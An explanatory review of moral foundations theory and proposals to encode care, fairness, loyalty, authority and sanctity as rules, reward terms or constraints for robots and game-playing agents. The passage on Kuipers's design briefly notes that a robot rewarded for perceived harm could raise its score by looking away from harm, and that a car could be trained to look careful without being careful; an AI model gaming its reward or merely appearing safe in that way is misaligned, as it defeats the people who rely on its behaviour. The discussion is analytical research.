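# Encoding care, fairness, in-group loyalty and other moral foundations as objectives for robots and multi-agent systems

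## Moral foundations theory and objectives for machines

Moral foundations theory is a social-psychological account of what people treat as moral matters. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others have revised it since. They argue that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have used this list as a specification. They propose robots that avoid causing harm, programs that share rewards fairly or favour their own team, and agents with an adjustable weight for each foundation. Judging these proposals requires knowing how solid the psychology is and a little of the language engineers use to specify a machine's objectives.

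### The five foundations

Haidt and Joseph were reacting against Lawrence Kohlberg, who had treated children's moral development as the growth of a single idea, justice. They surveyed anthropology, research on values and studies of other primates, looking for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared moral codes to cuisines, which differ enormously but must all please tongues with the same five kinds of taste receptor.

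Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, base the theory on four claims. People are born with a first draft of a moral mind, meaning they learn some moral lessons much more easily than others. Their culture then edits the draft. Moral judgments are mostly fast intuitions, and people reason afterwards, largely to defend those judgments to others. There are several foundations because human ancestors faced several recurring social problems, which the paper matches to the foundations as follows.

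| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Original triggers | Present-day triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and raising children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations |
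| Authority | Forging useful relationships within a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Sanctity | Avoiding communicable disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sexual behaviour that people regard as deviant |

The last two columns are important for anyone who wants to copy a foundation into a machine, because an evolved response reacts to cues, and those cues now appear where the original problem is absent. For example, someone who rages at a vending machine for keeping a coin is reacting to it as if it were a cheating partner.

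The evolutionary part of moral foundations theory is the least secure. In one experiment that Graham and colleagues rely on, young rhesus monkeys learned to fear a toy snake at once after watching another monkey recoil from it, but learned nothing from watching the same reaction to flowers. Evolution can therefore prepare an animal to learn some things, but this is weak evidence for an innate readiness for loyalty or sanctity. A formal model of how evolution could sustain all five foundations appeared only in 2025, in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* by Avataneo, Norman and Persico.

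The list of foundations was meant to be open to revision. In 2012 Haidt proposed liberty, with oppression as its opposite, as a sixth foundation, and honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency have also been proposed. To qualify, a candidate must feature in people's judgments of third parties, provoke an automatic emotional reaction, be widespread across cultures, show signs of innate preparedness and fit an existing evolutionary model. Graham and colleagues wrote that there might be 74 foundations, or 122, or only five, but certainly more than one.

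Moral foundations theorists sort the original five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together, are called the binding foundations.

### The questionnaire, and two kinds of fairness

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and others published in 2011. It has 30 items in two halves. In one half, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to judging right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. The scales run from 0 to 5, and averaging the answers for each foundation gives five scores, which form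 a moral profile of how much each foundation matters to that person. American liberals tend to score a little higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the other three.

Such a profile cannot be used directly as a set of parameters for a machine, because a questionnaire score measures how strongly someone endorses a concern, not how they would trade it off against another. A robot that has to choose between care and loyalty needs that trade-off specified. Scores of 4.2 for care and 3.6 for loyalty do not determine how much harm to a stranger a person would accept in order to help a friend.

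In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced the questionnaire and changed the theory. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that has supplied most of psychology's research subjects.) They wrote new items, tested them on people from 25 populations and kept 36, six for each foundation. The theory now has six foundations because they divided fairness into equality, which covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers intuitions that people should be rewarded in proportion to their merit or contribution.

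People's scores for equality and proportionality are only weakly related. In a survey of 3,902 people in 19 nations, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It ranged from 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates to −0.04 in Belgium, where knowing one score is almost no help in predicting the other.

The distinction between equality and proportionality is probably the most useful result in this literature for a designer. Suppose one delivery robot brings in nine parcels, another brings in one, and together they earn ten credits. Equality gives each robot five credits, while proportionality gives nine to the first and one to the second. An instruction to "be fair" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which rule to use.

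### How many foundations the data support

Researchers test the list of foundations with factor analysis, a statistical technique for identifying a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. In Graham's 2011 analysis, a model with five dimensions fit better than models with one or two, and studies in several other countries found the same. But as Atari and colleagues acknowledge, the five-factor model fell well short of the conventional thresholds for a good fit in all of those studies.

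The model performed worse in more varied samples. In a 27-country study cited in the 2026 review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, it failed to converge, meaning that the estimation reached no stable solution. Iranians and Americans answered in such different patterns that researchers could not compare their raw scores, and a study of young Muslim adults in Pakistan had similar problems. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, could not reproduce five factors with British respondents and suggested that two, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the answers. The individual scales also had problems with internal consistency, the degree to which the items of one scale move together. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, cite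 values as low as 0.24 for loyalty and no higher than 0.69 for fairness, against a usual minimum of 0.70.

However, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for at least five moralities across 30 societies, though particular items mattered more in some cultures than in others. Atari and colleagues object that this study divided societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups, when they lie along a continuum.

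Part of the dispute seems to have been about a poor questionnaire. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023), using data from 464,229 people, greatly improved the fit by accounting for differences in how people answer relevance items and agreement items. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) also found a model that fit the old questionnaire well, but only by using seven foundations, grouped under individualizing and binding factors.

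The new questionnaire drops the relevance items, and its six-factor structure held across all 19 nations. Comparisons of national averages for sanctity, labelled purity in the questionnaire, still need caution because about 40% of one class of the foundation's item parameters differed between nations, above the accepted maximum of 25%.

The two-group split had much weaker support. In an American sample, Atari and colleagues found that care and equality formed one cluster, while the other four foundations, including proportionality, formed a second, binding cluster. They found a single cluster in 16 of the 19 nations and two clusters in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. In Peru, one of the two clusters paired equality with sanctity. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, re-analysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers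 at one university in Ghana. They found support for the six foundations but only weak support for the two higher groups.

So an agent with one weight for individualizing concerns and another for binding ones builds in a pattern that is clear in the United States and in few other places. Giving each foundation its own weight is safer, but then someone has to justify more numbers. Even six weights may be too few. Wild and colleagues mention an analysis of American and British answers in which loyalty split into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation. The two may conflict, so the designers of a loyal robot need to specify to whom it should be loyal.

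### Rival accounts, and what none of them settles

Some critics think the whole list is wrong. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry developed an alternative theory, morality as cooperation, which starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. He argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so the kinds of problem determine the kinds of morality. *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, 2024) lists seven kinds of morality. Shared genes explain love of family, joint projects explain group loyalty, and exchange over time explains reciprocity. Disputes over resources explain the other four, which are heroism (winning by a display of strength or generosity), deference (yielding to the stronger party), fair division, and respect for property.

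Curry's list separates family from group, while Haidt and his colleagues put both under loyalty in moral foundations theory. It also separates returning a favour from dividing a windfall, which the older theory covers with one foundation, fairness. Heroism and property are separate items on Curry's list, and sanctity has no counterpart. An engineer may well find this list easier to work with, since each item is paired with a game.

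It is not clearly better supported. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested nine predictions about morality and politics on samples from the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and the internet. Deference was associated with conservatism in every sample, and the results gave some support for separating family from group and reciprocity from fairness. Most of the other predictions failed, which the researchers attribute largely to poor measurement of political views.

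Dyadic morality, a theory by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, instead reduces all moral judgment to harm. It holds that people judge an act wrong when they perceive an agent damaging a victim, and that someone who condemns a disloyal or impure act perceives a victim there too. If the theory is right, a machine needs only one moral quantity, harm, and a model of which people perceive harm in which situations. Atari and colleagues reply that single-principle theories have come from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) researchers studying WEIRD people, and that nobody has explained why humans should have only one morality. This reply has some force but doesn't refute the theory, because people can give distinct answers about loyalty and purity on a questionnaire and still perceive harm in both cases.

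Moral foundations theory describes what people moralise, not what is right. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative". The distinction matters for robots because the table of triggers lists immigration as a present-day trigger of sanctity, so a robot that faithfully reproduced human sanctity would shun immigrants. Whether to build a common human concern into a machine is a separate decision for the designer, and the theory supplies no argument for doing so.

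### Rewards, policies and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent, in the engineer's sense, is a robot or program that observes its situation and acts. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such agents, a number follows each action. This number is the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward grows. Designers usually count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that the agent maximises

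r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A robot trained to maximise a reward gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every square metre of floor it cleans, and loses nothing for breaking a vase, will learn to clean as if vases were worthless.

A multi-agent system is a set of robots or programs that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Here the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the rest, and the moral concerns about other parties get something to work on. The hard cases are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs, with the row player's first:

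| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, an agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so two agents that each maximize only their own payoff get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by both cooperating.

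Repetition can change this even if neither player has any moral concern. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and defect forever after that. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − γ) to each player. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 0.5 or more. Haidt's group traces the fairness foundation to this partnership problem. Cooperation in a repeated game therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a moral term in its objective, since the agent may cooperate only because it gives enough weight to future rewards.

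### Three ways to encode a concern

The simplest method is a rule that fires when its condition holds. For example, a robot could stop its arm when a person cries out. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rule for fairness as reciprocity would cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. Such rules need no training, anyone can inspect them, and they resemble the fast intuitions in moral foundations theory. But the machine must recognise when the condition holds, and for most foundations that is hard even for people. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, trained 27 students for two months and then kept the best five to label 16,123 online comments by foundation. They report that deciding which foundation a comment expressed, or whether it expressed a moral concern at all, was often difficult, and they included an extra label for moral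 judgments that did not clearly fit any of the six foundations.

A designer can instead add a term to the reward. In the model by Avataneo and colleagues, each player maximises the game's payoff plus a moral term. For care, the obvious version is the agent's own payoff plus w times the other player's, where w is the weight on care. Facing a cooperator, the agent then gets 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates only if w is above 2/3. Facing a defector, it gets 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so it cooperates if w is above 1/4. With w at 0.5, the agent cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, so a moderate weight on care does not produce moderately caring behaviour. A large enough payoff for defecting can also outweigh any reward term. If the payoff for lone defection rises from 5 to 10, the agent needs a weight above 7/3 before it will cooperate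 with a cooperator.

The remaining method lets the agent pursue its ordinary reward but limits the actions it may take. For example, the limit "never choose an action that could leave the other player with 0" rules out defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whether the temptation payoff is 5 or 5,000. However, against an opponent that always defects, the agent keeps cooperating and gets 0 in every round, unless the designer has written in an exception.

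## Design proposals for robots with moral reactions

Two proposals describe how a robot could react to a moral situation as people do, quickly and before any reasoning. Benjamin Kuipers (2016), in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, treated each foundation in moral foundations theory as a rule. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, instead wanted a robot's morality to grow out of its own experience of what is good and bad for it. Neither proposal includes a working robot, but both show how much a machine has to perceive before any moral rule can apply.

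### Six foundations as rules

Kuipers takes his architecture from Haidt's account of moral judgment, in which people judge quickly by intuition and justify their judgments afterward. In that account, reasoning rarely changes a person's own judgment, but the justification and the example of the judgment can shift other people's intuitions. Those people's judgments may later shift the first person's intuitions.

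The fastest layer of the robot consists of six rules, one for each of the original five foundations and one for liberty. Each rule contains a pattern and fires when the current situation matches it. Kuipers writes out one such pattern, for harm:

condition of patient A: happy or satisfied → sad or needy, caused by agent B

The patient is whoever undergoes the change, and the agent is whoever causes it. Suppose a care robot tidies away a resident's walking stick, and the resident goes from content to distressed. The rule fires because the robot caused that change.

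The pattern is crude. A dentist drilling a tooth fits it, but hurting someone who is already miserable does not, because the pattern requires the person to be happy at first. It also doesn't cover a passer-by who leaves a stranger to drown, since the passer-by did not cause the stranger's distress. Kuipers offers the notation only as a candidate, and a working version would need much more.

When a rule fires, the robot has an immediate emotional response, which it can interpret as a moral evaluation. Until it has learned a suitable action, the degree of match serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. Kuipers gives no numbers, but if taking the stick matched the harm pattern at 0.8, the robot might receive a reward of −0.8, and after enough such episodes it would learn to leave walking sticks alone. Once it has learned a policy, the robot can apply it directly and keep improving it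 with feedback. The design therefore combines two of the methods described earlier, using a reactive rule to supply the reward and reinforcement learning to produce the behaviour.

Under this arrangement, the reward depends on the harm the robot perceives, so a robot that sees harm could improve its score by pointing its camera away from it. Kuipers doesn't discuss this weakness. He also leaves open whether harm done by others should count. The robot has a reason to step in when it sees a beating only if such harm counts.

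### Slower reasoning and signals of trust

When the quick rules give unsatisfactory answers, a slower layer looks for a way to reframe the problem or recategorise the people in it. This layer also explains and justifies what the quick rules did. The exchange of examples and justifications across a society is slower still and can take decades, but its results eventually become new rules in the fast layer. Kuipers (2016), in *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, a revision of the first paper, cites the rejection of slavery and the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage as examples. A robot that took part in this exchange would have to explain its own judgments and learn from the explanations of others.

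The last component is signalling. People look for partners who will not exploit them, and try to show that they will not exploit others either. They can show others what kind of cooperation to expect by flying a flag or putting a sticker on a car, even if the act may have no moral importance in itself. For a self-driving car, the equivalent signals are stopping completely at a junction, flashing the brake lights before slowing, and driving slowly along a narrow street where parked cars block the view.

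Kuipers uses signalling to address whether a car with no time to brake should hit a child or endanger its passengers. He thinks there is no right answer at that moment, and that ethical driving has to start long before. If the car has visibly done everything to avoid accidents, the community has grounds to conclude that this one was unavoidable. He reasons similarly about a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five others. If such a practice became known, people would expect it to happen again and stop coming in for colonoscopies, and more of them would die of undetected cancer. Slowing down in a narrow street both is careful and looks careful, but rewarding signals is risky because a manufacturer could train a car to look careful for less money than it would take to make it careful.

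### Which foundations become behaviour

Kuipers names six foundations but specifies only the harm side of one, care. The table shows what the first 2016 paper provides for each, including behaviour he describes without assigning it to a foundation.

| Foundation | What the design contains |
|---|---|
| Care | A written pattern for harm and two pictures that the robot should recognise |
| Fairness | No pattern; the nearest behaviour is taking turns at a four-way stop, and the nearest principle is penalties for free riders |
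| Loyalty | No pattern; the nearest behaviour is refusing to betray a partner in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Authority | Only the name; traffic rules appear as useful conventions, not as deference to rank |
| Sanctity | Only the name |
| Liberty | Only the name |

Extending the notation to the other five foundations would require changing its structure. A fairness rule would need at least three patterns, for equality, proportionality and order of arrival. Order of arrival decides who goes first at a four-way stop, and it fits neither equality nor proportionality as Atari and colleagues use the terms. A loyalty rule would need a slot for group membership. Sanctity fits worst, because people may object to a disgusting act even when it hurts nobody, and the pattern cannot represent a wrong without a patient.

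Kuipers did not fill these gaps in later work. The revised paper still calls for quick rules in several distinct foundations, but it drops the harm notation. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) no longer uses the foundations. Its robot stores cases, each with four parts: a situation, the action someone took, the situation that resulted, and a moral evaluation of the whole. When two people are in conflict, the robot might retrieve a case where a fight ended in a killing, marked bad, and one where an argument ended in an agreement, marked good. It then aims for an agreement. After acting, when it has time, it works out whether the result was good for everyone and stores the new case. Clusters of similar cases can later become rules.

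He made the change because he thinks the boundary between right and wrong is too intricate for a few simple rules to describe. The new version keeps the before-and-after form of the old harm pattern, and the designer no longer has to decide how many foundations there are. But someone has to supply the evaluations. Mackenzie, in *A Focus on Trust*, an undated magazine profile of Kuipers, asks who would label such a database and whether they would agree. Trained annotators had difficulty labelling online comments by foundation, which suggests that the labellers would often disagree.

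Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, reduces the moral part of the objective to one concern, trustworthiness. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets a bonus for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperation is the better choice against any opponent once the bonus and penalty together exceed 2 points. Kuipers concedes that the result is sensitive to these values. The reading list for his 2026 ethics course, *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543*, starts with philosophical ethics, the prisoner's dilemma and trust, and assigns nothing on moral foundations theory, which he seems to have dropped without refuting.

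### Morality from the robot's own values

Balkenius and colleagues propose that a robot should learn right and wrong from its own bodily states and from watching others, rather than follow rules that come from outside. They object that a robot obeying Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids injuring humans, would need to understand the laws fully, foresee every consequence and always perceive the situation correctly.

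In their standard scene, a robot watches Agent 1 hit Agent 2, who cries out or grimaces. At a minimum, the robot should work out that Agent 2 is hurt and that Agent 1 is responsible, and on that basis have a fitting emotion such as anger or compassion. The emotion should then move it to reproach Agent 1 and possibly to prevent further blows.

Four quantities represent an emotion. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear the expectation of something bad. Relief follows when the bad thing fails to happen, and frustration when the good thing fails to happen. The quantities are separate because a robot can expect good and bad from the same event. A single number, the valence, sums up how pleasant the state is:

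V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

A robot with hope at 2, fear at 3 and all other emotions at 0 has a valence of −1. After an event, the valence of its new state is the valence of what happened minus the valence of what the robot expected. If it expected a scolding worth −3 and nothing happened, the new valence is 0 − (−3) = 3, which is relief. If it expected praise worth 2 and got none, the new valence is 0 − 2 = −2, which is frustration.

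Social emotions follow the same scheme. Shame, like fear, is the expectation of punishment, in this case social punishment such as contempt. Pride, like hope, is the expectation of reward, in this case praise. Humiliation also fits, since it comes from more punishment than expected and gets a negative value. The scheme fails for embarrassment, which Balkenius and colleagues class as a negative emotion. They trace one form of it to more praise than expected, but the formula gives excess praise a positive value.

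Balkenius and colleagues connect emotion to behaviour by using valence as the value that a reinforcement learner tries to increase. When Agent 2 cries out, the robot lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as if it had hit someone itself and seen the reaction. It also comes to expect more violence from Agent 1 and gives that agent a lower valence. It is less clear what the robot should learn about Agent 2, whose valence might rise in compensation or fall because Agent 2 is someone who gets hit. The researchers note that both occur, so a designer would have to make sure that the robot did not learn to dislike victims.

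They list seven competences that such a robot needs. In the hitting scene, these would do the following work.

| Competence | Its part in the hitting scene |
|---|---|
| Values grounded in the robot's body | Gives the robot a good and a bad of its own, onto which it can map another's pain |
| Development | Builds up moral values through long contact with people, as a child does |
| Social emotions | Lets the robot anticipate blame or praise for what it does |
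| Learning by observation | Lowers the value of hitting without the robot ever having hit anyone |
| Perception of causes | Connects the pain to Agent 1's blow |
| Learning consequences | Finds an action that is likely to stop the hitting |
| Understanding others' goals | Predicts whether stepping in will help or hinder each person |

The last two go beyond simple reward learning. The robot remembers pairs of actions and outcomes, so it can look up an action that leads to a desired outcome. To infer someone's goal, it looks for the goal that would have produced the movements it observes. If a person's path fits an attempt to reach an object, clearing the way helps and blocking it hinders. There is some evidence that humans develop this ability early. In an experiment that Balkenius and colleagues cite, 6- and 10-month-olds watched a figure struggle up a hill and strongly preferred a character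 who pushed it up to one who pushed it down.

A robot like this would probably acquire something close to care, because distress is visible and audible, but it would have more trouble with the other foundations. Balkenius and colleagues give the example of flying a flag upside down, which is a grave offence in some communities. Nobody shows pain, and the offence makes no sense to an observer who doesn't know what the flag stands for. They also admit that their robot has no language, so people couldn't tell it about such norms.

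The most serious problem is that the robot learns from humans. In a classic experiment cited in the proposal, children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A robot that learns by observation could likewise learn either to hit or that hitting is wrong, depending on whose reactions it attends to and where it spends its formative years.

### Recognising a moral situation

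Neither design works unless the robot can tell what is going on. Kuipers illustrates this with two pictures. One shows a man clubbing a seal, which is plainly harm. In the other, an older boy may be bullying a younger one and taking his lunch money, or the scene may be innocent, perhaps even caring. Human viewers are fairly sure it is bullying, but not certain. To reach the same view, a robot has to recognise that the two boys are part of the same situation, infer the kind of situation from their positions, expressions and behaviour, and judge their intentions. Computer vision could not do this in 2016, but Kuipers expected substantial progress within ten years.

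Balkenius and colleagues see an advantage in having a robot learn its morality from experience, because the robot has by definition already detected the situations it learned from. But this advantage extends only to similar situations. If a boy hides his fear from a bully, the robot has no cry or grimace to learn from. The robot would also need to tell a playful punch from a malicious one, and they leave that distinction to further experience.

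The progress that Kuipers expected has largely come from vision-language models, which process images and text together. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 of them, including models from 2025 in its current version. It illustrates 1,160 everyday violations of the six foundations with generated pictures and puts the main character's words in a speech bubble. The models had to judge whether the behaviour was wrong, identify the foundation it violated, and choose between a moral and an immoral line of dialogue. The table shows accuracy averaged over the tasks, beside ratings from an earlier study of how wrong people find violations of each foundation. Guessing would score about 38%.

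| Foundation | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human rating of wrongness (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 83% | 76% | 2.79 |
| Fairness | 91% | 85% | 2.80 |
| Loyalty | 70% | 69% | 1.99 |
| Authority | 72% | 66% | 2.34 |
| Sanctity | 64% | 62% | 2.81 |
| Liberty | 78% | 65% | 2.57 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 77%. The models did worst on sanctity, though people rated sanctity violations as the most wrong. The models also often mistook violations of other foundations for violations of care or fairness. If a robot used such a model to trigger Kuipers's six rules, its care and fairness rules would fire too often and the others too rarely.

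Yan and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written descriptions to find out whether a model had misread the image or misjudged the morality. Larger models in the same family made fewer visual errors but almost as many moral reasoning errors. Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. In one example, a man on a train announces that he will take the seat next to a woman. The ordinary version of a model correctly found nothing wrong, but the version that reasons at length before answering went back and forth over whether he might be a predator and finally condemned him.

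For the judgment task, Yan and colleagues made the innocent version of each scene by keeping the picture and changing the words in the bubble, so the correct answer depends on the words. The results therefore don't show whether a model could recognise the bullying in the silent picture. A robot in a playground would often have no text to read, and it would see continuous video instead of one clear image. However, OpenAI and Google have since released considerably stronger models, so the scores probably understate what a robot could recognise in late 2026.

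A rule that fires automatically may produce too many false alarms even when its accuracy is good. Suppose a robot judges 77% of harmful scenes and 77% of harmless ones correctly, and one scene in a hundred is harmful. It will raise about 30 false alarms for every real case it catches. The actual ratio should be lower, because most everyday scenes are easier to judge than the benchmark's closely matched pairs, but a school would soon stop using a robot that reproached innocent people even a few times a day.

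### Why copy human intuitions at all?

A more basic objection would apply even to a robot with perfect recognition. Kuipers adopts the foundations because Haidt's work gives them "substantial empirical support", but that evidence supports only a description of moral reactions. Basing a design on that description also requires the premise that these reactions are worth having.

Balkenius and colleagues largely accept the gap between acting on what one thinks is right, which their robot can learn, and acting in a way that is ultimately right, which they leave to philosophers. By their standard, a robot is moral if it acts consistently with its own emotional and causal appraisals, so a robot that learned among bullies could qualify.

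Kuipers has a better answer, which is that morality is worth having because it makes cooperation possible. If people could drive anywhere on the road, they would all have to drive slowly and defensively, so agreeing to keep to the right makes travel safer and faster for everyone. Rules against killing, stealing and lying work in the same way, since without them people would spend their resources on guarding themselves. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument. Ethics teaches people how to be trustworthy and how to recognise others who are. Trust lets them accept the vulnerability that cooperation involves, and cooperation produces the resources a society lives on.

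This supplies the missing premise, but the foundations lose their special standing. A rule is now justified only by its effect, regardless of whether humans find it intuitive, so each foundation has to pass the test separately. Care and fairness probably would, at least in some form. But in 2016 Kuipers listed as an open problem how to check whether a proposed moral rule improves outcomes for all members of society.

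Sanctity is again the hard case. Curry claims that morality is nothing but a means to cooperation, a view the philosopher Allen Buchanan calls the "Cooperation Dogma". Critics point to moral matters with no obvious link to cooperation, such as disgust, sexual rules, the treatment of dead bodies and the treatment of cattle in India. Kuipers settles for the weaker view that supporting cooperation is one function of ethics among others. He adds that some apparent exceptions do rest on trust. A community that looks after its disabled members and fallen comrades spends resources on people who cannot repay it, but its members can then risk a dangerous hunt, knowing that it will not abandon them. This explanation is plausible, but with enough ingenuity one could connect almost any custom to trust in this way, so the connection would not help a designer choose between customs.

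Cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it. Kuipers draws the moral rule "Don't rat on your partner!" from the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, and this rule is good for the two criminals but bad for everyone they rob. His 2023 version replaces the prisoners with two partners earning rewards, which removes the victims from the example but doesn't solve the problem. He acknowledges that presuming insiders are more trustworthy than outsiders helps a group cooperate but also encourages discrimination and racism. In the 2023 article, he grants that trust and cooperation within a society don't guarantee that it treats others well, and the case for impartial robots starts from this problem.

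The obvious repair is to count the effects on everyone, including outsiders, but this makes overall welfare the real standard. Kuipers argues that the robot still needs quick rules, because calculating everyone's welfare directly takes far too long for a car in traffic. The robot can review the rules afterwards. On this view, a moral foundation is a fast approximation to the welfare calculation, and a designer should keep it only where the two usually agree.

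## The five foundations written as changes to payoffs

Kuipers wrote out a pattern for only one foundation. Avataneo and colleagues, in their 2025 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, wrote a formula for each of the original five, as a bonus that an agent adds to its own payoff in a game. Kuipers would keep a moral rule if it makes society as a whole better off, while they ask whether an agent that follows the rule can compete with agents that don't. Their model has no robots, but each bonus is a reward term that a designer could add to an agent's objective.

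### Where each foundation puts the bonus

In the model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a game with two actions, cooperate and defect. The moral bonus affects what an agent chooses, but only material payoffs determine which kinds of agent become more common.

The agent gets a bonus of x for taking the favoured action against a cooperator and y for taking it against a defector, where x and y are each zero or more. Each foundation is a rule for picking the favoured actions. Two of the rules refer to the Kantian action, which gives the best total result if both players take it. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the Kantian action is cooperation, since mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In this game, the rules work out as follows.

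| Foundation | The bonus goes to the action that... | Against a cooperator (x) | Against a defector (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | leaves the other player best off | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Fairness | makes the two payoffs most equal | Cooperate | Defect |
| Loyalty | leaves the other player best off if they took the Kantian action, and worst off if they did not | Cooperate | Defect |
| Authority | puts the agent furthest ahead of the other player | Defect | Defect |
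| Sanctity | is the Kantian action, whatever the other player does | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Care and sanctity therefore always reward cooperation, fairness and loyalty reward matching the other player's move, and authority rewards defection. Fairness rewards defecting on a defector because payoffs of 1 and 1 are more equal than 0 and 5. Loyalty rewards defecting on a defector because the other player has behaved badly and defecting hurts them most. Adding the bonuses to the material payoffs gives the agent these totals.

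| | Care or sanctity | Fairness or loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 3 + x | 3 + x | 3 |
| Defect on a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 5 + x |
| Cooperate with a defector | y | 0 | 0 |
| Defect on a defector | 1 | 1 + y | 1 + y |

An agent cooperates with a cooperator if 3 + x is more than 5, so x must be above 2. It cooperates with a defector if y is above 1, and only care and sanctity can raise y that high.

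A caring agent with x = 3 and y = 2 cooperates with everyone. Two such agents get 3 each, but when one meets a selfish agent, the selfish agent gets 5 and the caring agent gets 0. With x = 3 and y = 0.5, a caring agent cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors, as a fair agent does.

A defector cannot exploit a fair agent that expects the defection, since both then defect and get 1. But two fair agents can also get stuck in mutual defection, because each prefers to defect if it expects the other to, and a larger y makes this harder to leave. An agent with the authority bonus always defects, so it exploits unconditional cooperators and gets 1 against anyone who expects it to defect.

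### The older formulas behind the rules

The five rules generalise utility functions that economists and psychologists already used. Avataneo, Norman and Persico work out the connections algebraically in *Online Appendix for The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*. The table applies the rules to the prisoner's dilemma above.

| Foundation | Older idea | What the agent maximises | Resulting bonuses |
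|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Altruism | own payoff + w × other's payoff | x = 3w, y = 4w |
| Fairness | Inequity aversion | own payoff − α × gap between the payoffs | x = 5α, y = 5α |
| Loyalty | Reciprocity | own payoff + ρ × other's payoff if the other cooperates; own payoff − δ × other's payoff if the other defects | x = 3ρ, y = 4δ |
| Authority | Concern for relative standing | own payoff + α × (own payoff − other's payoff) | x = 5α, y = 5α |
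| Sanctity | *Homo moralis* | own payoff + θ × the payoff if both players did what the agent does | x = 2θ, y = 2θ |

The altruism row follows from how much an altruist's cooperation raises the other player's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating raises that payoff from 0 to 3, which is worth 3w to the altruist. Against a defector, it raises the payoff from 1 to 5, which is worth 4w. Ordinary altruism therefore fixes the ratio between the two bonuses and makes y larger than x, so no altruist can cooperate with cooperators but not with defectors. A designer can build an agent that does this by setting x and y separately.

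Inequity aversion, which researchers have since built into learning agents, goes back to a 1999 formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, with one weight for being behind and another for being ahead. In this game, the weight on being ahead determines x, because an agent that defects on a cooperator ends up 5 ahead. If that weight is above 0.4, the agent prefers 3 each to getting 5 while the other player gets 0. The weight on being behind determines y and only strengthens the agent's preference for defecting on defectors, so an agent that dislikes only being behind never cooperates.

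*Homo moralis* is the invention of Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*. They gave the agent a degree of morality κ between 0 and 1 and had it maximise

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff if both players did what the agent does

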